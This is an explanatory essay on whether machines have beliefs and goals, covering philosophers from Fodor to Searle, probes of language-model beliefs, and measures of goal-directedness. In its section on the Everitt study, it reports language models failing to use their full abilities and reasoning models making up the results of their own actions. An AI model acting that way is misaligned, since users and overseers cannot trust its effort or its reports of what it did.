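4. It keeps the desires that are achievable and consistent with one another, and these become its intentions. Here it keeps only the recharging.
5. It selects a plan, which a programmer has usually written beforehand, and carries it out.

An engineer can search the robot's list of beliefs for the false one if it ignores a working lift, or look at how it chooses its intentions if it prefers recharging to an urgent delivery. The driver with the satnav needed to distinguish between these two kinds of fault.

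The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that human minds work in a broadly similar way. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that to have a belief is to have a representation in the head that is built from parts, like a sentence, and helps cause behaviour. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature and works a switch, but it has no parts that could be combined into a different thought. Fodor's theory therefore implies that the thermostat probably has no beliefs.

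In 1987 Fodor answered the example of the queen by distinguishing a program's rules from what it thinks about. The chess program explicitly represents where the pieces are, and these representations cause its moves. It doesn't represent the principle of getting the queen out early, so it doesn't literally think it should do this or want to. McCarthy had a similar view of the chess programs of the 1970s. He thought their beliefs were almost always about particular positions, and that many of their weaknesses came from having almost no beliefs about chess in general.

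Many developers now build agents around language models without giving the agents separate stores of beliefs and desires. Agiollo and Omicini call the resulting neglect of these concepts "eliminativism" and consider it a dangerous trend. Their main argument is that engineers need high-level concepts to design complicated systems well. They also note that many such agents keep written notes about their surroundings, which serve the same purpose as a store of beliefs. This is a sensible reason to keep the vocabulary, but it doesn't establish whether the language model itself believes anything.

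### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett thought looking for a stored sentence was a mistake. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, and *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* explains them with everyday machines. In the physical stance, we work from what the thing is made of. In the design stance, we assume it will do what its maker built it to do, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or circuits. In the intentional stance, we ask what a rational agent with certain beliefs and goals would do. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. A belief is then a real pattern in the system's behaviour, and no single part inside the system need correspond to it.

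A thermostat only just qualifies as having beliefs. McCarthy quotes with approval the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that if the owner puts the control on a radiator, it will "think" the whole room is hot and make the bed too cold. Describing the control this way predicts its behaviour correctly, but so does knowing that it responds to the temperature of whatever it touches. Dennett noticed that the same device could control something other than heating, and its states would then be about something else. He thought that fewer interpretations fit as we add senses and ways of acting to the device, but that there is no exact point at which real belief begins.

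The chess program is a much better example for him. Its opponent has no time to study the code, and can prepare for an early queen by treating it as something the program wants. We can test how good this description is. Suppose the queen could come out only to a square where it blocked two bishops and a rook, so that White's pieces had fewer moves in total. A program that wanted its queen out would still have some reason to move it there, but the one that counts squares would leave it where it was. "It wants its pieces to have plenty of moves" therefore predicts more than "it wants its queen out early". Someone could discover this by watching enough games, though reading the code would be quicker.

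A supporter of Dennett can accept that, since Dennett never said that the most obvious pattern is the best one. Block's machine is a more serious difficulty, because the intentional stance would predict its replies very well. Anyone who thinks the machine has no beliefs has to say that something about its internal workings matters, as well as its behaviour.

### Robots without a model of the world

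Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that much of the field had been wrong to rely on internal models. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) he proposed building robots from layers, each connecting sensing directly to action. The lowest layer keeps the robot from bumping into things, another makes it wander, and another sends it towards distant places. No central part keeps a description of the surroundings, because the robot can sense them again whenever it needs to.

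His student Jonathan Connell built a robot called Herbert that collected empty drinks cans from offices. One part drove it up to a can but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm began to reach out when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. As a result, if a person handed Herbert a can, it would take the can and carry on, although nothing in the robot represented the possibility of being given one.

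Brooks's approach works well for the thermostat. The strip operates the switch, and adding a belief between them explains nothing. The approach also doesn't need a desire to explain why the chess program brings its queen out early, since the count of squares is enough.

But the chess program still needs a representation of the board, because it compares positions that might arise several moves later and don't exist yet. Ana needs a representation too, since she sets off for a bus she can't see. Brooks showed that a machine can do a surprising amount without beliefs, as long as it can sense what it needs to know about. That is a good reason to be careful before ascribing beliefs to a robot that tidies an office, but a poor reason to do without them for a system that plans.

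### Searle on the thermostat

In his paper on the Chinese room, Searle quoted McCarthy's remark about thermostats and thought it showed where the whole approach had gone wrong. He wrote that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise refutes itself.

Searle didn't object to people saying that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but he thought they were speaking figuratively and extending their own purposes to their tools. He would say the same of the chess program that is said to want its queen out, and even of the stored chessboard that Fodor took to be a real representation, because in Searle's view the symbols stand for knights and bishops only for the people who use the program. McCarthy answered Searle's Chinese room argument with a version of the systems reply, in which a program might understand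 something that the computer running it does not.

Searle is persuasive against the claim that a thermostat has beliefs in the same way a person does. Very little would follow from its believing that the room is cold. For example, it wouldn't expect its owner to put on a jumper. McCarthy said much the same when he denied that the thermostat understands the concept of cold, so he and Searle disagree less about the thermostat itself than about whether its states should be called beliefs.

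However, calling all machine beliefs figurative leaves us without a way to describe a real difference. Suppose a chess program uses a camera to read the board, mistakes a bishop for a pawn, and makes a move that would have been excellent if the piece had been a pawn. Another program reads the board correctly but plays the same move because it has a bad rule for choosing moves. An engineer would have to repair the camera in the first case and the rule in the second.

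Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to avoid the dispute. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because they are attitudes to something that could be true or false, such as that it is raining. Chalmers suggests a wider class of "generalized" attitudes, which a system can have whether or not it has a mind. For example, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it should be 70. An engineer can use these attitudes to describe the two chess programs while leaving open whether either has a mind.

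### Criteria for belief in language models

Language models have made the question more pressing, because they produce fluent statements and nobody wrote down what they believe. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work well on language models. An economist can let someone choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, and see which she thinks is more likely. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect all of the model's internal activity and change parts of it to see what happens.

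Some people argue that a language model can't have beliefs because its makers trained it only to predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, and they came to keep track of what is true because this helped them reproduce. Keeping track of the truth might also help a model predict text, though whether any model does so is an open question.

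They propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like. Each is a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers, the representation should mostly mark true sentences as true.
- Coherence: it should give compatible answers to related sentences. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
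- Uniformity: it should work in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should use the representation in working out what to say.

Herrmann and Levinstein had tested earlier probes and found that high accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read some property from a model's internal activity. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the probes had not been detecting truth.

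Coherence isn't enough either, because a probe could pass a test of coherence by detecting what most Westerners believe, and those beliefs are fairly consistent with one another. Checking the probe's accuracy may not expose this, because researchers have to use facts that everyone accepts, where the truth and common opinion are the same.

The requirements resemble McCarthy's standards for a good dictionary, especially coherence and use. McCarthy didn't require the beliefs to be true, but Herrmann and Levinstein do on questions where they expect a model to be right, because they want beliefs to help explain its success. Uniformity is harder to justify as a requirement for belief. A model might store facts about cities in one way and facts about numbers in another, and rely on both. Herrmann and Levinstein defend the requirement partly by arguing that researchers need something they can measure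 and use for prediction. That is a good reason to want uniformity, but a weaker reason to deny that a model without it has beliefs.

The best evidence about whether a system uses a representation comes from experiments that change the representation. Chalmers describes a network that researchers trained on the board game Othello. They found activity in the network that showed whether a certain square held a black or a white piece. When they changed that activity to show white instead of black, the network made moves that suited a white piece on that square. The network seems to have represented the position and used the representation to choose its moves.

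Results are more mixed for facts about the wider world. Researchers altered another model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, the altered model didn't name the Eiffel Tower. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, it did fairly well on use, because it applied the new "belief" rather than just repeating it, but badly on coherence, because it applied the "belief" in only one direction.

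Chalmers wants a system that would keep a running log of a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then the judgement that a certain queen move has an 80 per cent chance of achieving it, and then the goal of making that move. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to produce such a log, because a model in which "earthquake" is active might believe that one has happened, suppose so for the sake of argument, or have an earthquake as its goal.

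Existing methods are far from providing such a log. Most check for one sentence at a time, which researchers have to choose beforehand. This work has also focused much more on belief and knowledge than on goals. For a language model, the satnav driver's question about the map is therefore easier to investigate than her question about the scenery.

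## Whether goals and beliefs can be inferred from behaviour

Researchers can read and alter the activity inside a language model, but people mostly learn about one another's beliefs and desires by watching and listening. In 1957 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each pointed out that this is difficult because a desire leads to a particular action only in combination with beliefs. Ana leaves the house at eight because she wants to catch the bus and thinks it goes at ten past. If she thought it went at noon, she would have the same desire but stay at home. Her belief about the timetable doesn't lead to a particular action on its own either. Someone who shared it but wanted to avoid a former boyfriend on that bus would wait for the next one.

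This is a serious problem for analytical behaviourists, who try to define a belief by listing what its holder would do. The list for Ana's belief has to mention what she wants, and the list for her desire has to mention what she believes. A behaviourist can reply that we should infer beliefs and desires together by looking for the combination that best fits everything a person does, but this works only if one combination fits better than all the others.

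### An umbrella and a bet

Suppose that people carry an umbrella whenever

$$p \times d > 1$$

where $p$ is how likely they think rain is, $d$ is how much they dislike getting wet, and 1 is the burden of carrying the umbrella. Ines thinks the chance of rain is only 0.2, but she hates getting wet, so her $d$ is 10. Jack puts the chance at 0.9 and doesn't much mind, so his $d$ is 2. Her product is 2 and his is 1.8. Both of them carry umbrellas, and someone who sees them in the street can't tell which of them expects rain.

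If the umbrella were heavier, with a burden of 1.9, Ines would still carry it and Jack would leave it at home, so we could tell them apart. But we would learn only about the product of $p$ and $d$. Someone with a $p$ of 0.5 and a $d$ of 4 would make the same choice as Ines however heavy the umbrella was.

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to use bets to separate beliefs from desires. In a simple version of his idea, we offer Ines and Jack a choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if a coin lands heads. Ines chooses the coin and Jack chooses the rain. To measure how likely Ines thinks rain is, we replace the coin with a bag of 100 balls and ask how many must be red for her to be indifferent between betting on rain and betting on drawing a red ball. She answers 20, so her $p$ is 0.2. If she stops carrying the umbrella when its burden reaches 2, her $d$ must be 10.

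The statistician Leonard Savage proved a general result of this kind in 1954. If a person's preferences among all such options meet conditions similar to those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, we can assign her utilities as they did, and only one set of probabilities fits her choices.

The method assumes a good deal about Ines. She has to want the money, believe that we will pay, and choose consistently. The £10 must also be worth the same to her whatever the weather. Suppose instead that she would need it for a taxi if it rained, and that this made it worth 36 times as much to her. If £10 on a dry day is worth 1, then the bet on rain is worth $0.2 \times 36 = 7.2$ to her. A bet on a red ball, when a fraction $r$ of the balls are red, is worth

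$$r\,(0.2 \times 36 + 0.8 \times 1) = 8r$$

The two are equal when $r$ is 0.9, so Ines would bet exactly as Jack does. We would wrongly conclude that she is nearly sure of rain and has a $d$ of about 2.2. Nobody values a taxi that much, but smaller differences cause smaller errors of this kind, and we couldn't detect them by offering her more bets for money on the weather.

We could ask Ines how likely she thinks rain is. This usually works very well, but it relies on our assumption that she wants to tell us the truth.

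### Perverse and indifferent agents

The bet also assumes that Ines picks the option she expects to be best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what an observer can infer without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows her entire policy, and so can predict what she will do in every situation.

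At least three very different pairs produce the same policy:

- A rational agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever Ines does in each situation, and 0 for anything else. It picks the action with the highest reward.
- An anti-rational agent gets −1 for doing what Ines does, and 0 for anything else. It picks the action with the lowest reward.
- An indifferent agent gets 0 whatever it does. Its planner ignores rewards and always produces Ines's policy.

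Suppose an observer knows everything Ines would do, including that she carries an umbrella on grey days. She may like being dry and act accordingly, she may want to get wet but always do what she likes least, or she may not care either way. More observation can't show which explanation is right, because all three fit everything she would do.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that Occam's razor doesn't solve the problem, at least when simplicity means having a short program, as it does for Legg and Hutter. Any pair that fits Ines must contain enough information to produce her policy, since applying the planner to the reward function gives that policy. The three pairs above contain little more than that, because a few lines of code can build each of them from the policy, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit. A sensible account of Ines also has to separate her wishes from her mistakes.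 For example, it would have to include how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for a box of chocolates, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine.

Even if we had the sensible account, reversing both its reward function and its planner would give another account, in which Ines wants the opposite of everything we thought she wanted. This second account would fit her behaviour just as well and be about as simple.

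Two parts of this argument depend on judgement. First, Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable programming language, because in a specially designed one the sensible account could be the shortest program. Legg and Hutter faced the same problem in choosing a reference machine. Second, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account is much more complex than the policy. They support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds in response to arguments.

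The anti-rational agent may also be less strange than it looks. An engineer can write a program to maximise a reward or to minimise a cost, and the two versions may run identically. Few people would say that the second version hates what it achieves. For a machine like this, the rational and anti-rational descriptions seem to be equivalent. But being soaked feels unpleasant to Ines, so it is false to describe her as loving it.

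The indifferent agent is harder to dismiss, because it resembles Block's machine, which follows a list and works nothing out.

In practice people agree fairly well about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that we can't have learned these from observation alone. Some of these assumptions probably come from knowing that other people are built like us. Jack knows how cold rain feels, so he has reason to think Ines is trying to stay dry. He would have much less basis for inferring the goals of an unfamiliar machine.

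### Purpose defined by behaviour

The founders of cybernetics defined purpose without referring to a machine's internal structure. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) described a method that examines only what an object does to its surroundings and how this depends on what the surroundings do to it. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.

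A homing torpedo fits this definition well. It picks up the sound of a ship and corrects its course until it reaches the ship. The example suited its time. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict an enemy aircraft's position.

But the object someone is trying to reach may be absent. Suppose a woman searches her flat for keys that she left at the office. A stranger who watched her lift cushions might think she was looking for coins. We explain her search by saying that she believes the keys are at home, but the definition was supposed to do without beliefs.

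A defender could answer that she would stop searching if she found the keys. But she would also stop if a colleague rang to say they were on her desk, and she was not looking for a phone call. To explain why the call ends the search, we have to mention her belief again.

A system may also have a goal that it never reaches. A torpedo that runs out of fuel was still chasing the ship, but it would count as having no purpose if we inferred goals only from the outcomes a system reaches. We could instead ask whether it would have hit the ship with more fuel. We would then have to decide which hypothetical changes to allow, because with enough changes almost any object would reach almost any target.

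The zoologist David McFarland distinguished three kinds of system. A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour when it reaches the goal, but has no particular way of getting there. A goal-seeking system tends towards the goal because of how it is built, and contains no representation of it. A goal-directed system contains a representation of the goal, which helps guide its behaviour.

Three toy robots could all end up under a lamp in different ways. The goal-achieving robot wanders at random and stops when the light is bright. The goal-seeking robot has a light sensor on each side, wired to the wheels so that it turns towards the brighter side. The goal-directed robot has a map marked with the lamp's position and drives there. If we record only where they finish, we can't tell them apart. But if we switch off the lamp, the goal-directed robot still drives to it, while the other two have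 no light to respond to.

So behaviour can reveal more than the 1943 definition used, if someone thinks of the right experiment. However, a robot without a map could also reach the lamp in the dark through a fixed series of movements that happens to lead there. To rule this out, we would have to start the robot from somewhere else.

### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) agree with Dennett that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, they score a goal by how much better we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues the goal, with some degree of competence, than by guessing at random.

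In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. It can tell which end the cheese is at, and goes left or right. If it goes towards the cheese with probability $q$, whichever end that is, its score works out as

$$\ln 2 + q \ln q + (1-q) \ln (1-q)$$

where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm and $0 \ln 0$ counts as 0. A mouse that chooses at random has a $q$ of 0.5 and scores 0. One that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two directions.

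A mouse that never goes towards the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because avoiding the cheese every time is no more likely to be an accident than finding it every time. They note that one could instead give such a mouse a negative score. Their approach handles an agent that expertly avoids reward better than Legg and Hutter's formula does, because it detects that the agent's behaviour depends systematically on the reward.

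We can't tell from the score why the mouse runs away, though. It may dislike cheese, or it may want cheese very much but have learnt to associate the smell with a cat. Chisholm and Geach described this difficulty, which also applies to a mouse that runs towards the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues also tested their measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then gave it perfect policies but enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, which made the goal easier. The score for this goal fell, because success became weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at anything.

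When the program instead searched for whichever goal best predicted the moves, the score stayed high, but the goal it found was narrower than the real one. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so its moves fit a goal of reaching only those squares, although the others would have served the agent's real goal equally well.

The result also depends on which goals we consider. If we allow goals that concern the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the maximum score, because we can say that its goal is to do exactly what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann's rational agent is an example. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only goals that concern something else, such as the cheese, but somebody has to choose those goals. They recommend treating the score as a measure of the evidence that a system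 has goals, so a low score doesn't show that it has none.

### Do language models try?

A student who fails an examination may have worked hard without being able to do the subject, or may have been able to do it and not bothered. Most measures of whether a system pursues a goal mix up ability and effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate

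$$\frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

They tested this on imaginary block puzzles of the kind AI researchers have used for decades, but with letters instead of colours on the blocks. A model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task it must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement is typically wrong by about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful model will measure each block several times.

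To measure a model's errors, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a model that makes errors of the same size and always builds with the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the simulated model averages 17, and the real one averages 16. The real model then scores 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

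In another task, the model is given the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, it also has to build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines all of this with the noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most failed to fully use their abilities on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so.

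The score differed from ordinary performance. No model built the towers perfectly in the version with interruptions, but two still scored very highly because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. Two GPT-4 models were almost perfect at carrying out a plan when that was all they had to do, but no better than the rest when it was part of a larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

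These models are now well behind the best available. The researchers also mostly left out models trained to reason at length, which kept making up the results of their own actions. The study is therefore more useful for its method than as a description of current AI.

The results allow explanations other than laziness. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, as Everitt and colleagues point out. A model that measures each block once may be pursuing that aim effectively. Or it may overestimate the accuracy of a single measurement. And if a model doesn't try on the separate measuring task either, the researchers will underestimate its ability and give it too high a score.

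*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines tests of behaviour with probes of internal activity. It reports that an agent coped well with changes to a task that didn't alter its difficulty, but irrelevant cues that resembled a goal could affect the agent. This is useful to know whether or not we say that the cue changed what the agent wanted.

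### The case against measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. They consider the mouse example without the cheese. Every route is then equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse searching for it looks the same as one wandering about. They conclude that by MacDermott and colleagues' definition, any agent counts as directed towards anything it can't affect.

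MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is 0 for any goal the system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that when 0 is the only possible score, it is also the maximum. This seems to misread the score. If it measures evidence, then 0 means we have none, even if no other behaviour would have given us any. The example does show that the mouse may want cheese and still score 0, like the woman whose keys are at the office. We can find out by watching the mouse when there is cheese.

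Their argument about granularity is stronger. When a mouse runs towards some cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese, anything that smells right, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. We can test some of the mouse's possible goals by swapping the cheese for a different kind or offering bread. But each description of a goal allows more precise ones, and nobody can test them all.

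An observer can still be wrong about the mouse's goal, for example by saying that it wants soap when it eats Cheddar and Brie and ignores soap. Two observers may reasonably disagree about whether to say it wants cheese or food, just as they may disagree about whether to call a colour blue or turquoise. The goal is somewhat indefinite, which is a problem for anyone who needs to specify exactly one, but it doesn't prevent anyone from predicting whether the mouse will go left.

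Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a system. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, which philosophers call multiple realisation. A probe, a program trained to identify goals from the internals of some systems, may therefore be useless on others. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then trained a probe to identify which task a network had learnt from its weights, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections. Neither this probe nor a more flexible version ever did better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks don't directly encode their goals.

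The experiment is very weak support for that conclusion. A network's weights determine what it does, so if the networks for the two tasks sorted points differently, their weights held a difference that the program failed to find. If they sorted points in the same way, there was no such difference to find. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the probing program may be at fault.

In a network with several layers, we can swap two units in a middle layer, along with all their connections, without changing what the network does, but its list of weights will be different. A program that compares raw lists of weights can therefore mistake two equivalent networks for different ones. Probes like those in the Othello experiment avoid this problem by reading the activity of one particular network.

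It is also odd to say that a network has a goal because it sorts points into groups. Its designers had a goal in training it, but the network doesn't try different ways of reaching anything. So although multiple realisation is a good reason not to expect one probe to work on every system, this experiment gives little evidence about whether a particular agent represents its goal.

### Recovering a model of the world

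We can infer Ines's beliefs about the weather from her bets because we assume that she wants money. Similarly, researchers can find out much more about what a machine has learnt about its surroundings if they can set its goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy must contain an accurate model of its environment.

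By a world model they mean something quite specific: for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many other things.) The theorem has these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe all of it. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities don't change.
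- The agent takes a goal as part of its input, and always does the same thing given the same goal and history.
- A goal can have up to $n$ stages, which the agent must complete in order, where $n$ is more than 1. It can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

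Given all this, anyone who knows the policy can estimate each probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose the agent always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible chance of success, so $\delta$ is 0.1. If $P$ is 0.5, the error is at most about 0.075 when the agent can handle goals with 101 stages, and about 0.024 with 1,001 stages. The limit is much less useful for rare events. If $P$ is 0.01, the error with 101 stages can be larger than $P$ itself, so an agent can do well without having learnt much about rare events.

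The proof works by giving the agent choices. For example, a robot has to press the button on an unreliable drinks machine ten times. It first bets on whether the machine will deliver more than $r$ drinks or at most $r$, and it succeeds if the bet is correct. If the machine works 70 per cent of the time, the chance of more than six drinks is about 65 per cent, and the chance of more than seven is about 38 per cent. A perfect robot will therefore bet on "more than" when $r$ is 6 and on "at most" when $r$ is 7. Someone who sees it switch between these values can work out, without pressing the button, that the machine delivers a drink between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. Having the robot press the button more times gives a closer estimate.

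This is very like Ramsey's method, except that the researcher tells the robot what to aim for. The theorem therefore doesn't solve the problem of inferring beliefs and desires together. It also assumes that the robot is competent, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann's observer couldn't make.

The agent has to be able to achieve goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is perfect at goals that depend only on the next step, but may fail at longer ones, its policy needn't reveal anything about the probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

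They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything around them.

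Richens and colleagues present the theorem as an answer to Brooks, who thought robots could do without models. It shows that an agent can't be good at a wide range of long tasks unless its policy contains a lot of information about the world. But Brooks was mainly interested in whether a robot needs a central description to consult, and the theorem doesn't settle that. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show what the agent knows or that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan.

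Suppose somebody works out the best action for every goal and every history, and stores the answers in a lookup table. A robot that follows this table has a perfect policy, so we can recover the drinks machine's probability from it. But the robot never considers how reliable the machine is. It looks up each action, much as Block's machine looks up a suitable reply. The robot's behaviour reflects a belief about the drinks machine held by the person who wrote the table.

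The size of such a table is again a reason to doubt that any real agent uses one. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 state-action combinations, so there are $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, possible goals that each list ten combinations to reach in order. An agent that can handle any of these goals has almost certainly found a more compact method than storing the answers. However, recovering the probabilities requires only a small selection of the goals, which a fairly short table could cover. The evidence that the agent has something better than a table therefore comes from its success on all the other goals.

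A world model recovered from a policy also can't be false in the way a belief can. The theorem's method recovers the real probabilities, because an agent that was badly wrong about them wouldn't be competent enough to meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues point out that the same method can recover an agent's mistaken expectations if we assume that the agent acts competently by the standards of its own model. But this assumes that the agent has a model, which is what we wanted to find out.

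They contrast their result with Savage's theorem, which can assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that has learnt nothing. Even a random policy fits some set of probabilities and utilities, such as one in which the agent is indifferent between all its options. Their own theorem requires the agent to succeed in the real environment, so it shows, as Savage's does not, that the agent's policy carries information about the world. That information alone does not amount to a belief.

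Two robots may behave identically even though one plans by consulting a stored estimate of how often the drinks machine works and the other follows a table. Suppose an engineer wants both robots to act as if the machine has broken. In the first robot, she can change that one number, and the robot will start fetching drinks from the kitchen, warning visitors, and leaving its coins behind. In the second, she has to find and rewrite every line of the table that involves the machine. A belief about the machine would have to be an internal state that represents the machine and helps to cause the robot's behaviour, and only the first robot has such a state.
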